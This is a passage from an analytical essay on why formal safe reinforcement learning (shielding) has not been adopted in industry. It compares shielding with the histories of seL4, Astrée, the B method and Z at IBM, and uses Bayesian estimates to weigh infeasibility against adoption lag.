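No respondent disagreed that the use of formal methods had been successful. We would expect that result from this way of finding projects even if many other projects had failed, because when a company abandons a method, the team may break up, leave the mailing lists and publish nothing. Woodcock and colleagues acknowledge that people who saw no value in formal methods were probably under-represented. *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a shorter account by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, stresses that the review is "not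 a statistical survey" and can't support general conclusions.

They also noticed that few published reports described a second use, although 75% of respondents said they would use similar methods again. Companies may not write about repeat use because it is less novel. But people who intend to reuse a method may not do so, and at CICS the method fell out of use even after a decade and a national award.

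### Later surveys and a moving target

For *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018), Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed 216 researchers and practitioners online. The respondents intended to use formal methods more than they had in the past, but found them hard to use and named scalability, skills and education among the main challenges. The results closely resembled those of a British survey from 1993.

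*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) draws on interviews with 30 people who prove properties of programs in industry and universities. They confirmed that the work requires a great deal of expertise, and complained about maintaining proofs and having too little control over automated tools. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (2026) cites surveys of experts in which the top barriers included poor training, a steep learning curve and academic tools without professional maintenance. It also reports first-hand problems with incomplete documentation and inconsistent terminology. Most of these complaints fit the lag explanation, but problems with scalability could also be a sign of infeasibility. Such studies provide little evidence about substitution, because people who have decided that testing is enough are unlikely to appear in interviews about proof.

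The same complaints have persisted even though provers have improved enormously since 1993. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods: From Academia to Industrial Practice*, argue that industry's needs advance each time researchers get closer to meeting them. As an invented example, suppose a prover can handle 10,000 lines of code when a typical program has 100,000. If both figures double over five years, the prover still covers only a tenth of the program.

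If this is right, the lag may not end on its own, because researchers could eventually verify any program in use today, but industry would be using something else by then. Huisman and colleagues base their view on their experience and workshop discussions, and don't measure the gap. Their examples include Facebook and Amazon, which both use formal methods even though they change their software quickly. The kernel and flight software that researchers verified was also small or regular enough for the tools to catch up.

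Shielding proofs rely on a model of the environment and don't depend on the neural network. They would become harder if companies kept moving learned controllers from well-understood machines into crowded streets and other places that are difficult to model.

Huisman and colleagues also observe that many successes depended on one determined academic who built a relationship with a company and adapted a tool to its software. Astrée has a similar history. A successful trial may therefore not show what would happen without such a person. In a 2018 talk, Barnes and Wallenburg of Altran said the question after a successful case study is "What about repeat usage?" Their answer was a major investment in friendlier software, corrected theories, testing and teaching.

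### Survivorship bias and the missing base rate

Survivorship bias is drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted while overlooking those that disappeared. In an invented example, ten formal methods have each worked on one full-size system by 1990, and industry uses none of them. By 2010, industry has adopted three, and the other seven have disappeared.

The three successes show that a method can be adopted after a long delay, but they don't show how likely that is. In 2000 all ten methods had gone unused for a decade, and seven of them were never adopted. A historian who writes about the three successes will find a long delay in each, which might lead a reader to conclude that delay is a normal stage on the way to adoption and that a method unused today will probably succeed later. If there had been 100 methods instead of ten, the same three histories would have been just as encouraging,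 although only 3% of the methods would have succeeded.

*Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek et al., 2024) collects examples from railways, chip-making equipment and cloud security, along with testimonies from industrial users. It is convincing evidence that formal methods have spread beyond safety-critical systems. But collections like this can't correct the bias toward successes by adding more of them, because they don't show how often adoption fails.

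For that, researchers would need a base rate, the share of comparable methods that industry eventually adopted. They would have to select the methods by a rule that ignores what happened later, such as including every method with a full-size demonstration between 1985 and 2005. They would then follow each one for the same length of time and apply one definition of adoption. A ten-year limit would miss the adoption of seL4, which took 15 years to get from its proof to a mass-produced car. Under a 15-year limit, a method first demonstrated in 2020 could not yet be counted as a failure.

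Any estimate of the adoption rate also depends on what counts as one method. Z largely disappeared from Hursley but survived at Praxis, so Hursley's programme would count as a failure, while the notation would count as at least a partial success. The most relevant comparisons for formal safe RL would be methods that need a model of the physical world, and there may not be many. If there were only ten and three had been adopted, a 95% confidence interval for the true adoption rate would run from about 7% to 65%.

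Nobody appears to have compiled such a list. Woodcock and colleagues started from projects already known to have used formal methods, and Jones and Thomas started from projects they knew personally. Even the present level of use is uncertain. Chiari and colleagues (2025, *Journal of Software: Evolution and Process*) say that significant questions remain about adoption in the wider software industry.

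### Did the stalled methods come back?

Advocates reply that many methods that seemed to have stalled later returned in automated form. For example, Jean-Raymond Abrial, one of the creators of Z, went on to develop the B method, in which engineers turn a specification into a program step by step and prove each step correct. Engineers used B for the safety-critical software of the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, in service since 1998, and of a shuttle at Roissy airport, in service since 2007. The Métro software required 27,800 proofs. People had to guide 8.1% of them, which took about seven months of work. The shuttle software required 43,610 proofs, and people guided 3.3% of them, which took under five months of work. Neither project needed unit tests.

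In the 1990s, the developers of the Mondex electronic cash card wrote a 200-page proof by hand because they thought a machine-checked one would cost too much. In 2006 researchers returned to Mondex as a test case, and mechanising the proofs cost only 10% of the original development budget.

Automated analysis has also entered ordinary engineering tools. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, about work at Rockwell Collins, notes that SCADE and Simulink, which are widely used to design aircraft and car systems, both have built-in formal verification. In the Woodcock survey, the share of projects using model checking, which automatically explores a system's possible states, rose from 13% in the 1990s to 51% in the following decade, while the share using proof did not change significantly. According to *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, hosted by SPARK's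 supplier, companies such as NVIDIA now use SPARK to prove critical software correct.

The reply shows that a method's disappearance from one company is weak evidence that its ideas can't work. But the version that returns is often less ambitious than the one that stalled. Facebook's Infer looks for memory errors and other common bugs, whereas the engineers at Hursley tried to specify what their software should do. Jones and Thomas observe that companies more readily accept tools that analyse finished code than methods that require formal specifications at the start. The argument also becomes impossible to refute if any later success with a related idea counts as a return, because no method could then be said to have failed.

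The benefits also depended on automating the laborious part of the work, which for B and Mondex was the proof. For shielding, the laborious part is the environment model, so comparable benefits would require easier ways to build and check such models; better provers alone would not be enough.

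## How much non-adoption shows

Nobody has a base rate for formal methods, so any judgment about formal safe RL has to rest on individual cases. These cases support two opposite arguments. One is that the proofs must be unobtainable, since nobody seems to use them. The other is that some software verification methods looked impractical for decades and then succeeded.

The table compares shielding with an aircraft monitor supported by a theorem, three kinds of proof that reached industry, and a formal notation that IBM stopped using. It leaves out the distillation column and the cooling plants because nobody is known to have tried a proof for either.

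| | Shielded RL | Proved flight monitor | Unit proof at Airbus | Astrée | seL4 | Z at IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 2015–17 | 1995 | 1969 | 1977 | 1969 | Still developing in 1981 |
| Full-size demonstration | None known | 2024, with a human pilot | Reported in 1999 | 2003 | 2009 | 1980s |
| First use | None known | None known with a published proof | 2002 | 2004 | By 2019; mass-produced car in 2024 | 1980s; little trace by 2011 |
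| Recognition by a standard | None known | 2017, for the architecture only | 2011 | 2011 | EU draft, not yet final | UK defence standard in 1991, later dropped |
| Property | No unsafe state, always or with a stated probability | Aircraft stays within set limits | Function meets its contract | No run-time errors | Kernel behaves as specified | Behaviour specified, not necessarily proved |
| Source of the model | Model of the environment, hand-written or learned | Simplified flight physics | Definition of C | Definition of C, computer details, input ranges | Definition of C, assumptions about hardware | Engineers' description of the software |
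| Substitute | Limits, interlocks, fallback controllers, operators | Tested limits, safety pilots | Unit tests, which cost more | Reviews, coding rules, tests | Unproved kernels such as QNX | Ordinary design and testing |

Unit proof, Astrée and seL4 all had a full-size demonstration before anyone used them in a product, and were in use before a standard recognised them. Shielded RL has not had a full-size demonstration.

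### The argument from practice

The argument for infeasibility has three premises:

1. People who run learned controllers want proofs of safety.
2. If anyone could supply those proofs at an acceptable cost, these people would already be using them.
3. They are not using them.

If all three are true, nobody can supply the proofs at an acceptable cost.

There is good evidence that users do without the proofs. The possible exceptions are Mobileye's theorem about driving rules and any unpublished analysis behind Auto GCAS.

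It is much less clear that users want proofs. The building managers in the chiller trials could accept small breaches, and the column had interlocks. But some plant owners quoted in the Japanese guidelines wanted more assurance than anyone could give.

Ordinary software provides a longer record of what users want. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, cites an analysis of several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers. Only about ten were due to software errors, mostly wrong doses in radiation treatment. Hoare credits software's reliability to strict design reviews, well-targeted tests, years of removing errors from products in use, and deliberate over-engineering. Hoare, who invented the logic behind unit proof, thus describes these practices as successful substitutes for proof.

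That success may not carry over fully to learned controllers. *Retrospective* (Hoare, 2009) argues that testing works so well because it tests the programmer. Careless programmers keep failing and leave the profession, and those who remain write good code. But nobody writes a trained policy line by line. Tests can still expose engineers who design poor rewards or simulators, but a policy that fails a test may just be trained further until it passes. That is more like fixing one bug than improving the people and methods that produced it.

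Accidents didn't create the demand for proofs that Hoare had expected. When a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, managers responded with more testing, which was reasonable because a test that ran the faulty code would have revealed the error. Industry became interested in verification because hackers exploit faults that no reasonable test programme would find. For learned controllers, the nearest equivalent would be a series of failures in conditions that nobody could have tested.

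Shields may also attract users because they can speed up learning. In a simulation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone that was trying to hit it. With a shield, the delivery drone never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time it took without one. Faster learning is a small benefit for a plant like the one at Yokkaichi, where the controller learned quickly in a simulator.

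### Would users have adopted the proofs by now?

The argument also depends on nine years being long enough for adoption. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1999) summarises a 1985 study in which Redwine and Riddle traced technologies including Unix, structured programming and formal verification. These took between 11 and 23 years, and 17 on average, to go from a formulated concept to being ready for the profession at large. Once a technology had been developed, it took another 7.5 years on average to become widely available.

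Readiness for a whole profession requires much more than one industrial user, so we should expect a first use sooner than these figures suggest. Pfleeger also notes that the study defined "technology" loosely, mixing products with general principles. Like most such histories, the study covers technologies prominent enough to trace.

Some technologies spread much faster. Pfleeger points out that programmers were writing Java while its standard was still changing, and that companies adopted a well-known scheme for improving software development before anyone had measured its effects. People who want a technology badly enough don't wait for it to mature. If owners of learned controllers wanted proofs that badly, we might expect at least a few to have used the early shielding tools, despite their awkwardness. None is known to have done so, which suggests either weak demand or a serious technical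 obstacle, and is harder to explain by lag alone.

The lack of reported use is also less surprising if there are few potential users. Pfleeger uses a scheme by Everett Rogers in which the boldest 2.5% of a technology's audience adopt it first. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation with a learned controller in service had a 2.5% chance of having tried a workable proof method by now. The chance that none had tried one would be 60% with 20 such organisations and 8% with 100. Learned controllers are still new in industry, so 20 may be closer to the real number of organisations using them in physical equipment where safety matters.

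### The argument from history

The opposing argument has two premises:

1. Other formal methods went unused for decades before industry adopted them.
2. Formal safe RL resembles those methods in the ways that mattered.

The conclusion is that industry will probably adopt formal safe RL too.

The claim about unused decades is true of unit proof and Astrée, but for most of those decades neither method could handle real flight software. Infeasibility was therefore the correct explanation until researchers removed the obstacle. This history is a good reason to keep funding research on formal safe RL, but it doesn't show that today's methods are good enough and only lack users.

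An earlier version of the infeasibility argument shows how such a judgement can go wrong. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, rework it and use it elsewhere. They expected that nobody would willingly read a long proof about a program, so such proofs would never earn that trust.

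They also objected on practical grounds that real programs keep changing and are hard to specify, and that success with small programs may not carry over to large ones.

Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, judges that seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert show that the 1979 paper was too pessimistic. The objection about readers became much weaker once a small program could check every step of a proof. Frequent changes took a lot of work but turned out to be manageable. Andronick reports that the seL4 team maintains more than a million lines of proof and holds back any change that breaks a proof until someone repairs the proof.

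Recto thinks De Millo and colleagues made a stronger argument when they doubted that verification would extend from toy programs to real systems. That doubt applies directly to shielding, whose best results come from games and grid worlds. The seL4 proof shows that such a doubt can be wrong, but one surviving success can't show how often it is wrong.

### How good is the analogy?

Formal safe RL differs most from the software cases in what its proofs cover. Unit proof and Astrée analyse the program itself, while a shield's proof is about a model of a column, a road or an aircraft, and the real system can differ from that model without anyone noticing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the 2017 paper that introduced shields for RL, calls the need for such a model the method's main downside.

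Defenders of the analogy can reply that software proofs also depend on assumptions about physical things. The seL4 proof assumed the hardware works. Souyris and colleagues report that aiT, Airbus's qualified tool for calculating an upper limit on running time, contains a model of the processor and its memory controller. The tool deliberately errs on the high side, much as a cautious shield does.

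The software successes were narrow too. Astrée can analyse programs of 500,000 lines with almost no false alarms, but only because its developers specialised it for one family of control programs. A shield that worked only for altitude limits on one type of aircraft could be just as useful, despite being equally narrow.

This reply is convincing for some machines. The aiT case shows that certification authorities can accept a proof that depends on a model of a physical device. But engineers design a processor to behave predictably, and every copy behaves almost identically, whereas chillers and their sensors change with use, as the cooling trials showed. The analogy is therefore fairly good for an aircraft's altitude, worse for a chemical plant, and poor for a street full of pedestrians.

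Shields that learn their model from data, like those of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, narrow the gap, but they still depend on assumptions about rare events that a proof about a C program doesn't need.

The lack of a full-size demonstration is also a serious difference. Shielded RL today is comparable to unit proof before the experiments reported in 1999, or to Astrée before it analysed the A340's software. The Guardrails flights went further, but with a human pilot in place of a learned controller. One could object that demonstrations need a willing user, as Airbus was, so their absence may reflect a lack of interest. That would be evidence for substitution more than for infeasibility.

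Formal safe RL has one advantage over software verification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that a shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works, so engineers can retrain the controller every week without repeating the proof. By contrast, re-proving seL4 after a small change could take a person-year. The 1979 objection that programs keep changing is therefore much weaker against shields, at least while the machine and its surroundings stay the same.

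### What nine years without adoption adds

A simple calculation shows how much weight the lack of adoption can bear. The numbers are invented, but they make the assumptions explicit.

Suppose we start with even odds that formal safe RL is infeasible, meaning that no one will ever adopt it because it can't be made to work at an acceptable cost. If it is workable, assume that it has the same chance of being adopted in any year, given that it hasn't been adopted yet. This is called exponential waiting. If half of all workable methods find a user within m years, the chance that a workable method is still unused after t years is

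2^(−t/m).

An infeasible method is certain to be unused. If p is the starting probability of infeasibility, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

p / (p + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/m)).

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* appeared in August 2017, so t is about nine years. The later review dates the first work to 2018, which is probably its year of formal publication.

If the median adoption lag is 20 years, the chance that a workable method would still be unused after 9 years is 2^(−9/20) = 0.73. The probability of infeasibility then rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73) = 0.58. If the median is 5 years, the chance that a workable method would still be unused is 0.29, and the probability of infeasibility rises to 0.78.

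If the longer lag is right, nine years without adoption is very weak evidence of infeasibility. It would raise a 20% belief in infeasibility to 25%, and an 80% belief to 85%.

### Which lag and which starting date?

The median of 20 years suits a count that starts with the theory, because under exponential waiting it means an average wait of about 29 years, similar to the 27 and 33 years between theory and use at Airbus. The median of 5 years suits a count that starts when the method works at full size. It means an average of about 7 years, close to Redwine and Riddle's 7.5 years from a developed technology to wide availability.

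The 2017 paper introduced a theory and tested it in several learning scenarios, which is far from a full-size demonstration. Combining the paper's date with the short lag is therefore a mistake, so 0.58 is the better of the two estimates.

The next table shows the probability of infeasibility for other starting dates, again from even odds.

| Start of the count | Years | Median lag 20 years | Median lag 5 years |
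|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex architecture, 1995 | 31 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Shields for conventional systems, 2015 | 11 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Shields for RL, 2017 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Column under direct learned control, 2022 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Guardrails flights, 2024 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

A 1995 start is hard to defend because there were few learned controllers to protect. A 2022 start is more defensible than it might seem, since a plant can't use a proof about a learned controller until it has such a controller. For the short lag, the best available start is 2024, and even that is generous because a human was flying.

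The formula would also have misled someone who applied it to unit proof in 1999, 30 years after Hoare's logic was published. With a median lag of 5 years, it would have given a 0.98 probability that unit proof was infeasible, and with a median of 20 years, 0.74. Airbus put unit proof into service only three years later. Hoare had judged the wait better. In 1968 he expected that industry would not widely use the method until after he retired, which he did in 1999. One successful method can't validate the longer lag, but it does show that assuming a short one can give a badly wrong answer.

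The assumption of a constant yearly chance of adoption is also doubtful, because a method is unlikely to find industrial users in its first years, while its tools barely work. If even a workable method needed at least 11 years, like the fastest in Redwine and Riddle's study, nine years without adoption would be certain whether or not the method was feasible, and the probability of infeasibility would stay at 0.5.

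Medical statisticians face the same problem when they try to tell patients who are cured from patients who have not relapsed yet. Their "mixture cure model" has the same form as the calculation above, with one group that will never have the event and another that has not had it yet. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) show how easily this model can mislead. They simulated 5,000 patients, none of whom were cured, followed each for two to three units of time, and applied standard tests. The results indicated that about 55% were cured, because the simulated risk rose and fell in waves and the follow-up had ended during a lull. With longer follow-up, the apparent cure rate fell to about 25%.

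Adoption may also come in waves, for example after a new standard or a serious accident. When follow-up is short, even data from thousands of patients can't show whether an event will never happen or just hasn't happened yet, so nine years of observing a single method can't show this either.

### How substitution changes the result

The calculation so far has assumed that users would adopt any workable method sooner or later. If existing safeguards are good enough, they may never adopt it. Let d be the probability that users want the proofs enough to adopt them once they are workable. The chance that a workable method is still unused then becomes

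(1 − d) + d × 2^(−t/m).

For the nine years since 2017, the probability of infeasibility becomes:

| Chance that users want the proofs | Median lag 20 years | Median lag 5 years | After an unlimited wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The last column is the most important. If users are unlikely to want the proofs, even a century without adoption would be weak evidence about whether the proofs are possible. For a plant like the one at Yokkaichi, where interlocks already handle the dangerous deviations, 20% may be too high.

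A workable method can also disappear before anyone adopts it. Putter and Andersen give a medical parallel, using data on 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants. A cure model suggested that older patients were somewhat more likely to be cured, but many of them had died of other causes before they could relapse. Similarly, a method may never come into use for reasons unrelated to whether it works. A research group may lose its funding, or companies may choose conventional predictive control over learned controllers, which would leave no learned controllers for shields to protect.

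### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Waiting longer is a poor way to decide whether formal safe reinforcement learning is infeasible or just not yet adopted. Specific changes and serious attempts to use the methods would be much more informative.

Pranger and Könighofer say that with TempestPy, specifying a model becomes "the remaining requirement rather than the primary integration challenge". If missing software was the main obstacle, researchers outside the developers' own circle should start publishing work that uses shields within a few years. Researchers are useful to watch because they have no plant with interlocks they could use instead of shields, so substitution explains less of their behaviour.

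More grid-world papers that use shields would show little, because grid-world models come ready-made. Pranger and Könighofer plan similar automatic translation for Isaac Lab, a library for training robots in simulation. Widespread use of shields there would be stronger evidence that formal safe reinforcement learning is feasible but not yet adopted, although the shields would still have to work on a physical robot.

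Non-adoption is most informative where the dynamics are well known and there is no simple fallback, as with uncrewed aircraft that must stay above a minimum altitude. Suppose someone demonstrates a shield around a learned controller on such an aircraft, there is a 90% chance that users would want it, and the median lag from demonstration to adoption is 5 years. If nobody has adopted it after ten years, the probability of infeasibility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. For ordinary plants with a 20% chance of demand, it would rise only to 0.54.

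Failed attempts would be more informative still. First attempts often go badly, as Rockwell Collins found with RAISE, so suppose that a workable method succeeds in 40% of serious attempts. If five independent teams tried and all failed, the probability of infeasibility would rise from 0.5 to 0.93, far more than nine years without reported use can justify. The teams would need to say what stopped them, because a model that nobody could validate is a different obstacle from a computation that took too long.

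AI systems can now write long proofs about software, which reduces the human labour needed for proofs but leaves the other work much the same. If full-size proofs for learned controllers soon appear and users adopt them, a shortage of proof labour was probably the obstacle. If the proofs appear but users don't adopt them, substitution is the better explanation. If they appear only for games and simulators, the obstacle is probably the model of the physical world. An AI system can help write that model, but somebody still has to measure how far the real brakes or valves depart from it.

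Software verification is a precedent for proofs becoming much easier without being widely adopted. Hoare estimated in 2009 that faster computers and better algorithms had together made automated proof about a trillion times more powerful since 1969. He thought this was why verification researchers now found it easier to use proof tools than to do without them. Most of the software industry still did not use them. Ten years later, Andronick wrote that verified software had not become standard practice. Hoare expected that engineers would always reach a point where specifying a property cost more than it was worth and testing was adequate and cheaper.

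Proofs are becoming easier to produce, and this change may go further than earlier ones because AI systems can also do much of the expert work that earlier tools left to people. For learned controllers, the first results will probably come from aircraft and spacecraft, where engineers already have good models. If easier proofs don't lead to adoption even there, a shortage of experts will be a much less plausible explanation.
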